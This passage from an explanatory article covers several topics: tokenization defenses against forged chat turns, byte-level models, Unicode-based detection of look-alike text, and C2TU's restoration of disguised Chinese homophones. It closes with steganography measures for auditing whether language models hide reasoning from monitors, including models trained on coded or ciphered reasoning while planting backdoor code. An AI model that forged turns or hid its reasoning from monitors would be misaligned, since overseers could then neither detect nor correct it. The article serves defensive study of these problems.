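Deleting or masking the marker text would also prevent the confusion, but it would damage the programmer's tutorial. To measure this damage, the researchers asked five models to copy, identify, count or remove marker text in 200 passages. The models averaged 8.5% with standard tokenization, partly because a model that tried to copy a marker could end its own turn. They averaged 2.2% when software deleted the markers first and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

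The method does not stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document. Forged tool results succeeded in 7.4% of tests, down from 33.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded in 92.8%, down from 99.9%. The success rate of forged system messages, which imitate instructions from the operator, rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The marker text was still visible in the message, and models often responded to how it looked.

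Nameless tokenization helped more when the operator also told the model to treat the user's message as data. That instruction reduced the success rate of forged user turns against one Llama model from 98.3% to 50.0%. The tokenizer can encode quoted markers differently from real ones, but the model still has to learn not to confuse them.

### Cutting the input again, or using bytes

To reduce a model's dependence on one way of splitting text, an operator could split ordinary input differently before the model receives it. This lowers accuracy if the model isn't retrained. When Steger and colleagues added an average of three extra splits per token to the input of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, its scores fell by 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general tests and by 11.5 points on the spelling game. The extra splits also give the model about four times as many tokens to process.

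Fine-tuning on random cuts avoids most of this problem, since the operator can go back to the canonical cut afterwards. Training a model from scratch on random cuts reduces quality more. The tiny model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 (lower is better). Its accuracy on school science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%.

A more thorough alternative is to give the model individual characters or bytes. Computers usually store text in a format called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and three for most Chinese characters. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a byte-level model needs no learned vocabulary. Such a model receives "river" and "ryver" as sequences that differ in one position out of five, much as a person sees them. *Bolmo* (2025) notes that byte-level models still have a tokenizer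 in effect, since UTF-8 splits text into symbols from a set of 256.

Models handle spelling much better when they read text as bytes instead of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte-level and token-based models on CUTE, a test with tasks such as spelling words and replacing letters. At 200 million parameters, the byte-level model scored 99.2% and the token-based one 69.9%. At three billion, the scores were 99.9% and 80.8%.

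The advantage was much smaller when TokSuite tested altered questions. The ByT5 model lost 22% of its accuracy on average, the same as three of the models with ordinary tokenizers. It may have been at a disadvantage, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens and a byte holds less text than an ordinary token. ByT5 trained on 100 gigabytes of text, while the others trained on 216 to 477. But when Altıntaş and colleagues trained four of the models on equal amounts of text, the pattern of robustness stayed much the same.

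The main drawback of byte-level models is that they turn text into longer sequences, which take more computation to train on and process. ByT5 needed an average of 5.8 tokens per word across the five languages, while the most compact tokenizer needed 1.5. Wang and colleagues found that byte-level models did better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but worse with the same amount of training computation. The comparison is not entirely even, because the byte-level models also had two training aids that the ordinary ones lacked.

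*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that models which predict text in order largely overcome the penalty for using bytes instead of tokens as they grow, while models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a text do not. Some newer designs group bytes inside the model, and *Bolmo* reports that the most recent of these match ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), the leading language models still rely almost entirely on multi-character tokens.

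*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a compromise that adds spelling information to each token's embedding. The model keeps its tokenizer, and its sequences stay the same length. In the earlier example, the embedding for "river" would include information about its five letters. But the tokenizer would still split "ryver" into four tokens, and the model would still have to connect them with "river".

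The choice between tokens and bytes matters less for many of the disguises in earlier sections. A Cyrillic letter shares no bytes with the Latin letter it imitates. Changing the vowel in the Korean block 한 to make 헌 changes two of its three bytes. The Chinese words for "harmony" (和谐) and "river crab" (河蟹) take six bytes each and match in only one. Those bytes reflect the characters' places in Unicode's numbering, so a byte-level model would still have to learn from other evidence that the two words sound alike.

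## How can a filter recover the intended word?

A filter can try to turn disguised text back into ordinary text before checking it. For look-alike letters, it can use a published table of similar characters. Homophones are harder, because replacing every word that sounds like an insult would make many harmless posts look insulting. The filter has to use the rest of the sentence to judge whether the writer meant the word as written. Current methods do this fairly well for words on a list, but they still miss new code words and meanings that depend on shared knowledge.

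### What Unicode normalisation merges

Unicode often has more than one way to store what people regard as the same character. Ç can be a single character or a C followed by a separate cedilla. A word list that contains only one version will miss the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard conversions that remove such differences.

The most common conversion, NFC, merges only versions of a character that should look and behave the same. It turns C plus a cedilla into Ç, and it joins separately stored Korean letters into one block. A stronger conversion, NFKC, also merges characters that look different but stand for the same letter or number. It turns a circled 1 into an ordinary 1, and the single character ﬁ into the two letters f and i.

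NFKC can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium therefore warns against applying it blindly. It compares NFKC to converting text to lower case, which helps to identify a word but can lose information. A filter can normalise a copy and keep the original so that no information is lost.

Neither conversion affects plain English letters, so "seggs" and "ryver" come out unchanged. "River crab" (河蟹) also stays the same, because Unicode does not treat characters that only sound alike as equivalent.

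### Comparing look-alikes

Normalisation also leaves Cyrillic letters alone when they imitate Latin ones. For these, the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table in its security standard. The table gives each character a prototype, which it shares with the characters that look like it. A program uses the prototypes to convert a word into a "skeleton". For text that runs from left to right, it does the following:

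1. Separate accented characters into letters and marks.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Separate any accented characters that the replacements have introduced.

Two words count as look-alikes if their skeletons are identical. "Paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic. All 32 mixtures of Latin and Cyrillic letters that look like "scope" share one skeleton, so one word-list entry can catch them all.

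The comparison sometimes produces false matches. The digit 1 and the letter l have the same prototype, so a product code could match a word. Removing invisible characters can also make two real words identical. In Persian, one such character distinguishes a word meaning "a letter" from one meaning "names of". The Consortium accepts some false matches because measuring how similar two characters look would take more computation and better data. It also says that skeletons are not for display. A filter should therefore use them to find possible matches and then check the original text.

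A developer could build a similar table for sound, with one prototype for each Mandarin syllable. But the table would convert "meaning" (意义) and "objection" (异议) to the same string, because both are pronounced yìyì. A filter could use the table to find the words a writer might have meant, but it would need another method to choose between them.

### How C2TU restores a homophone

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes C2TU, a system that uses a language model to choose the intended word without extra training or a written prompt.

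C2TU starts with a graph that links any two Chinese characters that can sound alike. The graph ignores tones and allows for characters with several pronunciations and for regional accents that merge certain sounds, such as n and l, or a final n and ng. The graph for one of the two test sets has 3,613 characters and 141,683 links.

C2TU also has a list of abusive words in their original spelling. Some disguises, such as "spicy chicken" (辣鸡, là jī) for "rubbish" (垃圾, lā jī), are so common that existing lists of abusive words include them. The researchers changed these back so that C2TU would replace the disguises with the original words.

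C2TU then compares every stretch of a post with the listed words of the same length. A stretch matches if each of its characters is identical to the corresponding character in the listed word or linked to it in the graph. "Spicy chicken" matches "rubbish" because là and lā differ only in tone and the second syllables are identical. But "clean" (干净, gānjìng) also matches "troll" (杠精, gàngjīng, someone who argues for the sake of it), because the graph ignores tones and treats gān and gàng as similar.

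To remove false matches like this one, C2TU asks whether the sentence becomes more probable with the listed word in it. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result is a tiny number, so programs work with its logarithm instead. If X is the original sentence and X′ is the sentence after the replacement, the comparison is

D = log P(X′) − log P(X)

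C2TU makes the replacement if D is above zero. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) The log probabilities in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Sentence | Possible replacement | log P(X) | log P(X′) | D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This film is spicy chicken" | rubbish | −42.0 | −36.5 | 5.5 | Replace |
| "I ordered the spicy chicken" | rubbish | −24.0 | −30.0 | −6.0 | Keep |
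| "The room is very clean" | troll | −20.0 | −31.0 | −11.0 | Keep |

In the first sentence, the model rates "rubbish" about 245 times (e^5.5) as likely as "spicy chicken". In the second, the verb "ordered" makes the food meaning much more likely. A filter using the model can therefore treat the same two characters differently in a film review and a restaurant order, which a word list cannot do.

Most large language models predict each token from the text before it, so the probability of a single word would take no account of the words that follow. Comparing whole sentences solves this problem. The probability of a word given the text on both sides is the probability of the whole sentence divided by the probability of that surrounding text. The surrounding text is the same for both words, so it cancels out when the model compares them:

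P(listed word | surrounding text) / P(original word | surrounding text) = P(X′) / P(X)

C2TU was much less accurate when it could use only the text before the word. Another version uses BERT, an older kind of language model trained to fill in hidden words. This version hides each character of the word in turn and averages the log probabilities that BERT assigns to the hidden characters.

A post can contain several possible disguises. C2TU makes the replacement with the largest gain, then recalculates the gains for the rest, because restoring one word may make the next easier to interpret. This worked better than making all the replacements at once.

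The method assumes that the writer meant whatever people write more often. It may give a low probability to an unusual insult that the writer intended, and it may rate a common insult as more likely than an odd but innocent phrase.

### How well C2TU worked

The researchers tested C2TU on two collections of Chinese posts. The homophone part of ToxiCloakCN has 4,586 sentences and a list of 387 abusive words. COLDataset has 10,415 sentences and 115 listed words, and the researchers created its homophones themselves. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for restoring whole sentences. A disguised sentence counted as correct only if the system restored every disguised character and changed nothing else.

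| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every match | 3 | 64 |
| SCOPE | 6 | 10 |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned on abusive posts | 27 | 59 |
| Simple-CSC | 41 | 57 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 16 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt | 20 | 32 |
| C2TU with BERT | 59 | 83 |
| C2TU with Baichuan2-7B | 70 | 89 |

Replacing every match failed on ToxiCloakCN because it changed so many ordinary words. About 260 of every 10,000 characters in the collection were disguised. Replacing every match changed 241 of these, and 1,874 characters that it should have left alone. C2TU with the Chinese language model Baichuan2-7B changed 179 of the disguised characters and only 18 of the others. Its check of the sentence therefore prevented 99% of the false changes, but missed about a quarter of the disguises that matching had found.

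The test favoured C2TU because the program that disguised the posts chose its words from the same lists that C2TU used to restore them, apart from some cleaning of the ToxiCloakCN list. Nearly every disguised word was therefore on C2TU's lists. Of the other methods in the table, only replacing every match had such a list when processing a post. Some of C2TU's lead must come from this advantage, and its score would probably be lower on a real platform, where people also disguise words that nobody has listed.

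Three people also checked 200 restored sentences from ToxiCloakCN. At least two of them found no remaining disguise in 89% of C2TU's sentences, compared with 77% for Simple-CSC. This measure is more forgiving because it accepts a restored word that differs from the original. It also doesn't count harmless words that the system changed by mistake.

Newer language models did not improve the results much. C2TU scored 67 on ToxiCloakCN with Qwen3.5-7B and 70 with the older Baichuan2-7B. Qwen3.5 found more of the disguised characters but restored fewer of them correctly. Ma, Yu and colleagues conclude that the matching and checking matter more than using a recent model. That seems right for models of this size, but the researchers did not test a leading 2026 model, either inside C2TU or with a prompt.

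C2TU can also use a graph that joins similar-looking characters in place of the sound graph. With that graph, it scored 95 on whole sentences, against 68 for Simple-CSC. An operator could therefore keep the same checking step and use separate graphs for sound and appearance.

### Spelling correctors and models that encode sound

SCOPE and Simple-CSC come from research on correcting Chinese spelling mistakes, which is a similar problem. People who type in pinyin often choose the wrong character from the menu, so their mistakes are often homophones too.

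SCOPE is a BERT-based model trained both to correct characters and to predict their pronunciation, which should help it connect characters that sound alike. Simple-CSC instead leaves an ordinary language model unchanged and favours corrections that resemble the original character in sound or shape.

SCOPE's poor score shows that information about pronunciation is not enough. Spelling correctors are trained mainly on accidental mistakes in standard writing, while the test posts were full of slang, abuse and deliberate changes. Fine-tuning SCOPE on 2,790 abusive posts raised its score on ToxiCloakCN from 6 to 27. A corrector can also change unusual wording that has nothing to do with abuse. C2TU avoids most of these errors by considering only changes that would produce a listed word.

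### Asking a language model what the word means

A general language model needs no fixed list, so it could in principle restore any word. The low scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the C2TU test are weak evidence against this approach, because the prompt included no worked examples and required the models to output only a corrected sentence of exactly the same length, without first reasoning about the sound.

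*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models work out homophones or remember them. The researchers collected 365 homophones from Chinese social media, such as 蕉绿 (jiāolǜ, "banana-green") for 焦虑 (jiāolǜ, "anxiety"). They then made spellings that people do not normally use. Some, such as 浇律 ("pour-law"), changed both characters of the familiar spelling but kept its sound. Others changed the tones as well. The models saw each word without a surrounding sentence.

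| Model | Familiar spelling | New spelling, same sound | New spelling, different tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 52% | 37% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 34% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5% | 3% | 1% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points between the first two kinds of spelling. It should have been about equal on both if the model had relied only on sound, so the model had probably memorised many of the familiar spellings. But it still restored about half of the new ones, which it could hardly have done from memory alone. The two small models could restore very few spellings they had not seen before.

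Models did better when they were given the word in a sentence, worked examples, or instructions to reason step by step. Adding the pinyin helped little, as in the earlier test on disguised abuse.

In Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *PhonoThink*, the same group trained a small model to go through the missing steps. One of their examples is "Iced KuoLuo tastes so refreshing!", in which 阔落 (kuòluò) stands for 可乐 (kělè, "Coke"). The trained model does the following:

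1. Find the word that does not fit, in this case 阔落.
2. Write its pronunciation.
3. List words that sound similar and could fit the sentence.
4. Choose the best one.

Before training, the model made mistakes in the intermediate steps. It picked out "iced KuoLuo" instead of "KuoLuo", and its list of candidates repeated "iced Coke" several times. The researchers trained it on exercises in pronunciation, similar-sounding words and filling gaps, along with about 2,900 examples of the full procedure. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each step separately. Accuracy on their artificial sentences improved by nearly 50%, and the seven-billion-parameter model came fairly close to a much larger one.

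The method depends on the model detecting an odd word in the first step. "KuoLuo" stands out because it has no meaning of its own in Chinese. But 肽键 (tàijiàn, "peptide bond"), which Chinese users have written for 太贱 ("too mean"), is a real scientific term, so only the rest of the sentence can make it look odd, and in a biology lesson it would look normal.

### Algospeak, from known terms to new ones

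*Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) used GPT-4 to decode English terms that Steen and colleagues had collected from TikTok two years earlier. GPT-4 decoded 79.4% of them correctly without any context. When given an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it decoded 13 of them, raising the total to 98.5%.

GPT-4 decoded all 17 words in which symbols or numbers replaced letters, but only 13 of the 21 emoji. It also misread "le dollar bean", which stands for "lesbian", as the Lebanese pound.

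These results overstate how well GPT-4 would have done as a filter. Fillies and Paschke specified the kind of change in each prompt, and they revised the prompt until it worked for more than half of the terms of that kind. The terms had also appeared in news articles, so GPT-4 may have been trained on explanations of them, as the researchers acknowledge.

In a follow-up, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 new sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and changed up to about half the words in each, using seven kinds of algospeak. They then tested whether seven models could recover the original words and, separately, whether they could recognise the misinformation.

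The stronger models had little trouble with simple respellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid". Newly invented code words were much harder. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only about 40% of the time, even when a sentence contained just one. In the earlier study, GPT-4 decoded five of the seven repurposed words, but those were already in use. These results come from different models and tasks, but they fit the Chinese evidence that models do much better with familiar disguises.

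The study probably understates recovery somewhat, because an answer had to be at least 95% similar to the original wording, so a good synonym might have failed. The researchers also invented the code words themselves and did not test whether people could understand them, though a code word that neither people nor software can decode is useless for spreading a message.

Some models still detected the misinformation when they could no longer restore most of the changed words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that detecting a harmful text and understanding it rely on partly different clues. The unchanged words could explain much of this, since a sentence about masks and oxygen may still be recognisable as misinformation when an emoji replaces "die". A filter should therefore not have to restore every word before it classifies a text.

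### Restoring Korean, Japanese and Arabic

C2TU's two steps, finding candidates and choosing between them, should also work for other scripts, although each script would need its own way of finding candidates.

For Korean, a program could link similar-sounding letters instead of whole characters, and allow a consonant to move from one block to the next. Lee and colleagues include a restoration task in KOTOX, in which a model receives a disguised neutral sentence and must produce the original. In another task, the model must turn a disguised toxic sentence into a readable, non-toxic one. That could be useful for rewriting a post but not for moderating it, because the moderator needs to know the original message.

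In Arabic, the main difficulty is often that a disguised word could stand for many different words. If the word is written in Latin letters, a language model could try each possible Arabic spelling in the sentence and see which fits best. A filter could handle dotless Arabic in much the same way, by listing the words that share a dotless form and looking for the one that fits.

Japanese number puns would need a list of readings instead. The program would also have to keep 4649 as a number when it is only a price. A restoration program in any language must be able to leave text unchanged, or it will find a hidden word in every ambiguous text.

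### What restoration misses

C2TU can recover a disguised word only if the original is on its word list. Someone has to add each new insult, because the system cannot identify new slang on its own, according to Ma, Yu and colleagues. Their graph needs fewer updates than the list because the pronunciation of Chinese characters changes slowly. When they expanded the graph to nearly 21,000 characters, the score on ToxiCloakCN fell only from 70 to 68.

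The published system also does not handle split characters, emoji or homophones that cross between languages. Readers often have to decode emoji in two steps. Some Google Maps reviewers used emoji for "spicy chicken", which a reader has to name in Chinese before hearing the word for "rubbish". Another review used emoji, including an elephant, to say that some ginger was like ginseng. The Chinese word for "elephant" sounds like the word for "resemble", and even the annotators had trouble with this review.

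Other code words don't sound or look like the words they replace. Even a filter that listed "tulips" as a code word for bank deposits could not determine from the word alone whether a post was about the banks or a garden. The surrounding conversation, the date and the writer's other posts might help, but C2TU processes one text at a time.

Restoring the intended word correctly does not always reveal what a writer thinks. Wan and colleagues had models predict the star ratings of coded reviews, both in their original form and with the codes replaced by meanings that human annotators supplied. They measured the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, so a lower number means more accurate predictions.

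| Model | Coded reviews | Same reviews, decoded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 |

Decoding helped the two small models most. It made almost no difference to Gemini and DeepSeek, perhaps because they could already understand many of the codes or infer the overall opinion from the rest of the review. For reviews with two to four stars, GPT-5-mini did better when the researchers hid the coded words than when they decoded them. A review can mix praise with complaints, so a strong word may mislead a model about the overall rating even when it is decoded correctly.

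### Checking both versions

Restoration can reveal disguised abuse, but it can also introduce mistakes, so a filter should check both the original text and the restored version. If it checks only the restored version, it may miss open abuse that the restoration program changed by accident.

Suppose a filter catches 55% of disguised abuse in the original texts and 80% in the restored ones, with false alarm rates of 2% and 3%. These figures are invented. If the operator flags a text when either version fails the check, the combined rates must fall within these limits:

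- Detection rate: at least 80% and at most 100%
- False alarm rate: at least 3% and at most 5%

The lower limits apply if the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one misses, and the upper limits apply if the two checks overlap as little as possible. With 99,000 harmless texts, the operator could expect between 2,970 and 4,950 false alarms. The exact number depends on how often both checks wrongly flag the same texts, so the operator has to test them together.

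Flagging a text only when both the original and the restored version fail the filter would reduce false alarms to at most 2%, but the detection rate would be no higher than 55%. It would also miss well-disguised posts, which restoration is supposed to find, because they look harmless in their original form. A disagreement between the two results is therefore a reason to examine the post more closely rather than clear it.

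C2TU's comparison could help identify which disagreements need attention. If restoring a word makes the sentence hundreds of times more probable, the restoration is probably correct. If D is close to zero, both readings are plausible and a person may need to decide. But D measures only whether the listed word fits. The restored word could still appear in a joke, a quotation or a complaint about abuse, so the filter needs a separate check for harm.

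### Checking the answer as well as the request

A chatbot's operator can also filter its answers. Suppose a support service wants to offer a helpline to people who mention anxiety, and a user writes that they feel "banana-green", a pun on anxiety. The filter on incoming messages detects only a fruit and a colour. If the chatbot understands the pun, though, it will probably reply about anxiety in ordinary words, which a filter on its answers can detect without decoding the pun.

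If the chatbot misses the pun and talks about bananas, the answer filter will find nothing. This would matter less for a harmful request, because a chatbot that misunderstands the request is unlikely to give a harmful answer. Checking answers is therefore most useful when the chatbot interprets the request better than the filter does, which can happen when the two models differ in training or tokenizer.

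The answer check also has weaknesses. A chatbot may copy the user's spelling, so the operator should restore disguised words in answers too. The check runs only after the model has generated the answer, and it can interrupt harmless conversations. If a student asks why people write "spicy chicken" online, a helpful answer has to mention "rubbish". The filter needs to see the question and the answer together to recognise this as a language lesson. On a social network there may be no answer to check, because the intended reader is another person.

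### Who reviews the uncertain cases?

Ma, Yu and colleagues argue that a person would need to confirm every flag in any real use of C2TU. This would protect users from automatic punishment, but it could take a lot of staff time, because most flags may be false when disguised abuse is rare. An operator with few reviewers could first send them the cases where the two versions disagree or where a wrong decision would do the most harm. It should also have them check a random sample of the texts that passed, to find abuse the filter missed.

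Reviewers need to see the post as written next to the restored text. C2TU, for example, wrongly restored 女省, a disguised form of 女生 ("girls"), as 女性 ("women"), apparently because 省 can also be pronounced xǐng, which resembles 性 (xìng). The difference hardly matters here, but the same kind of mistake could put an insult into a post whose writer never used one, and a reviewer who saw only the restored text couldn't tell.

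The choice of word list matters as much as how accurately the filter restores the words. With a list of political terms instead of insults, the same method could help a government find posts about "river crabs". The researchers require users to get their permission, and promise not to give it to government agencies or companies closely tied to governments. But they have published the code, so this promise may be hard to enforce.

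## How can hidden content be defined and detected?

C2TU and similar systems look for disguises that depend on sounds or shapes many people know. But two people, or two AI models, could agree on a private code made of ordinary words, and a filter would then have no disguised words to restore. Researchers have defined this kind of hidden content in two main ways. The older definition compares messages that may hide something with ordinary messages, and a newer one compares how useful the same message is to different readers.

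### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, presented the standard example at a conference in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter, and will separate them at the first sign of a plot. Encryption would give them away, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look innocent to the warden.

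The warden may also forge letters, so the prisoners attach a code that lets each check who wrote a letter. In a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that they can use part of this code for secrets. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing a valid code. If the prisoners use eight of those bits for a secret message, the other 12 still limit the forger to one chance in 4,096. The visible letter doesn't change, and under reasonable conditions the hidden channel can be as hard to detect as the underlying cipher is to break.

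### How much can a letter hide?

Ordinary wording can also hide information. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* points out that "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling", "I could use a snack" and "It's time for lunch" all mean roughly the same thing. A writer who can choose freely among n phrasings can convey log₂ n bits, so choosing among these four could convey two bits.

Suppose a letter has eight places where the writer can choose between two equally natural synonyms. The letter then has 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, so the choices can carry eight bits. A week has 168 hours, so two prisoners who had agreed beforehand on a version for each hour could use one ordinary letter about the weather to set the time of their escape.

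These choices can carry at most eight bits, and the prisoners can safely use all eight only if people pick both synonyms equally often. Usually one is more common, and a code that treats them as equally likely will change how often each word appears.

### Cachin's definition

The cryptographer Christian Cachin used this kind of change to define how well a message is hidden, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2004. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter reads x, and Q(x) the probability that a letter with hidden content reads x. Cachin measures how far apart they are with a quantity called relative entropy:

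D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum covers every possible letter. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so D is 0. The warden then cannot do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. A larger D gives the warden more evidence about whether a letter hides a message.

For example, suppose people normally write "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time, but the prisoners' code uses them equally often. For one choice,

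D = 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Eight independent choices with the same percentages give a total D of about 2.2 bits. A warden who flagged every letter that used the rarer synonym in at least four of the eight places would catch 64% of the letters with hidden messages and wrongly flag 6% of the ordinary ones. If people normally used both words equally often, D would be zero and the same rule would flag 64% of both kinds of letter.

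The prisoners could avoid this by keeping to the usual 80–20 balance, but each choice could then carry at most about 0.72 bits. The eight choices together would carry at most 5.8 bits, too few to give every hour of the week its own version.

When D is small, no test of a single letter can do much better than chance. If D is 0.01 bits, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most about six percentage points, by a standard inequality. The warden may still succeed by collecting many letters from the same prisoners, because the small differences add up.

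### A warden with limited time

Cachin's definition allows for a warden who can carry out any calculation, however long it takes. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a version for wardens with realistic computing power. They measure a warden's success by its advantage:

advantage = |P(flags a letter with hidden content) − P(flags an ordinary letter)|

A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. The warden who counts rare synonyms has an advantage of 58 percentage points. A system is secure in this sense if the advantage of every efficient test becomes negligible as the prisoners' secret key gets longer. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

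Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and modern encryption depends on them. The letters may differ statistically from ordinary ones, but the warden would need an impractical amount of computation to detect the difference.

### Why a pun needs no key

A pun requires much less preparation. A Chinese prisoner could complain about censorship to another prisoner by mentioning a river crab, with no secret key or earlier agreement, but a warden who speaks Chinese could understand it too.

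Both definitions depend on whether any test, or any efficient test, could separate the two kinds of letter, not on what a particular warden can understand. Someone who mentions river crabs unusually often would fail such a test, yet a warden who reads only English might never suspect anything. For wordplay, a measure that depends on who is reading would be more useful.

### No agreed sample of innocent reasoning

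A warden can check two prisoners' letters for hidden messages by comparing them with other prisoners' letters. For an AI model's chain of thought, it is hard to find similar text to compare against. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. To collect innocent examples, researchers would first have to know which examples hide nothing, which is what they are trying to find out. Normal reasoning also varies widely between models and training methods, so one model's reasoning may be a poor standard for another's.

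Strange wording does not settle whether a text contains hidden content. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 with very unusual word choices, and say it is unclear whether these were a code or harmless. Training can leave odd habits in a model's writing that serve no purpose. Modern language models also make steganography that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense possible in practice, and comparing its output with even an ideal sample of innocent text would not expose it.

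### Who benefits from the message?

Anwar and colleagues therefore look at what readers can do with a message. The prisoners hide a plan because they want to act on it, so the hidden part should help someone who knows the code more than someone who doesn't. The researchers compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who does not.

Both readers do the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements:

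benefit = score with the message − score without it

gap = receiver's benefit − comparison reader's benefit

normalised gap = gap / receiver's benefit

In an invented example, both readers answer 50% of the questions correctly without the message. With it, the receiver answers 92% correctly and the comparison reader 54%. The receiver gains 42 percentage points and the comparison reader gains four, so the gap is 38 points. Dividing 38 by 42 gives a normalised gap of about 0.90, so the comparison reader missed about 90% of the receiver's gain.

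When researchers suspect a model of hiding its own reasoning, they test it as both sender and receiver. The model first writes out its reasoning on a problem. The researchers then give it that reasoning in a new prompt and ask for an immediate answer, so that it can't work through the problem again. The comparison model gets the same prompt.

The gap depends on usable information, which is what a given reader can get out of a text. Encrypting a letter removes none of its information in the mathematical sense, but it makes the letter useless to anyone without the key. A letter in French is similarly useless to someone who reads only English.

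The same measure can describe a pun. Suppose readers have to guess whether a post criticises censorship, and would be right half the time without seeing it. A mention of river crabs might raise accuracy to 90% for a Chinese internet user who knows the joke and 85% for a Chinese speaker who has never seen it, but leave an English speaker with a literal translation at 50%. The internet user is then 40 points more accurate than the English speaker, but only five points more accurate than the other Chinese speaker. With a private code, both of the other readers might stay at 50%.

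The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. One bit signalling whether a prisoner should run tonight could produce a large gap, while a long hidden poem unrelated to the task would produce none.

The gap is also an average over many messages, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether a particular text hides something. It is also imprecise when samples are small. If each of the four scores in the first example came from a separate set of 100 questions, chance alone could easily move the gap by 18 points in either direction. With 10,000 questions per score, this would shrink to about two points. Giving both readers the same questions may help, but an auditor would still need a large test to find a small gap.

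### Testing the gap on known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content they had created themselves, because current models had shown only limited ability to hide their reasoning. In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, general knowledge and coin-flip problems. The same model then read the original text as the receiver, while the comparison reader read a copy with some words in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

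When the comparison reader was an identical model, the normalised gap rose from 0 with every word readable to 1 with every word in cipher. So the measure responds to how much of the text is readable, but the receiver never had to decode anything.

A more demanding experiment trained models with reinforcement learning to track a coin through a series of flips. One model learned to reason in plain words. Another used two code words, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third had two code words for each side. The researchers then tested the models as receivers and comparison readers for each other.

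| Receiver | Comparison reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Plain words | 0.01 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Four code words | Plain words | 0.92 |

In both of the middle rows, the comparison reader lacked two code words, yet one gap is more than twice the other. A reader that already knows "Sun" and "Moon" may guess the other words more easily. Anwar and colleagues conclude that auditors have to measure how well a reader understands a code and cannot predict it by counting unfamiliar words.

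They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher. The model had to solve programming problems while adding a hidden function that a secret input would activate, and the receiver and comparison readers had to find that input from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

These experiments also show that the gap, unlike the older definitions, doesn't depend on whether a text looks innocent. It measures whether a comparison reader can use the text. Reasoning in an obvious cipher can therefore have a gap of 1, even though any warden would notice the cipher. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" interchangeably, so an auditor who needs to know whether the reasoning is also inconspicuous has to test that separately.

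### Choosing the comparison reader

A weak comparison reader can make the gap misleading in either direction. It may fail to follow open reasoning, which makes the reasoning look like a code. It may also gain more from the reasoning than the receiver does, because it performs worse without it. For this reason, the gap was negative for text with little or no cipher when the researchers used a Qwen model with three billion parameters as the comparison reader.

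A newer model is not always a better comparison reader. In the cipher experiment, comparison readers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 could partly read the cipher because the receiver was a version of the same model, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered. If the safeguards interfered, they account for part of the larger gap. An auditor can check for this by using several comparison readers, because a gap that remains with capable readers from different model families is better evidence of a private code.

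More reasoning can also help the comparison reader break a code. Anwar and colleagues made the comparison reader keep reasoning about the coin-flip texts before it answered. As they allowed it more tokens, the gap shrank and the reader more often wrote explicitly that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. A breakable code may therefore look private if the comparison reader has to answer at once.

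### Choosing the task

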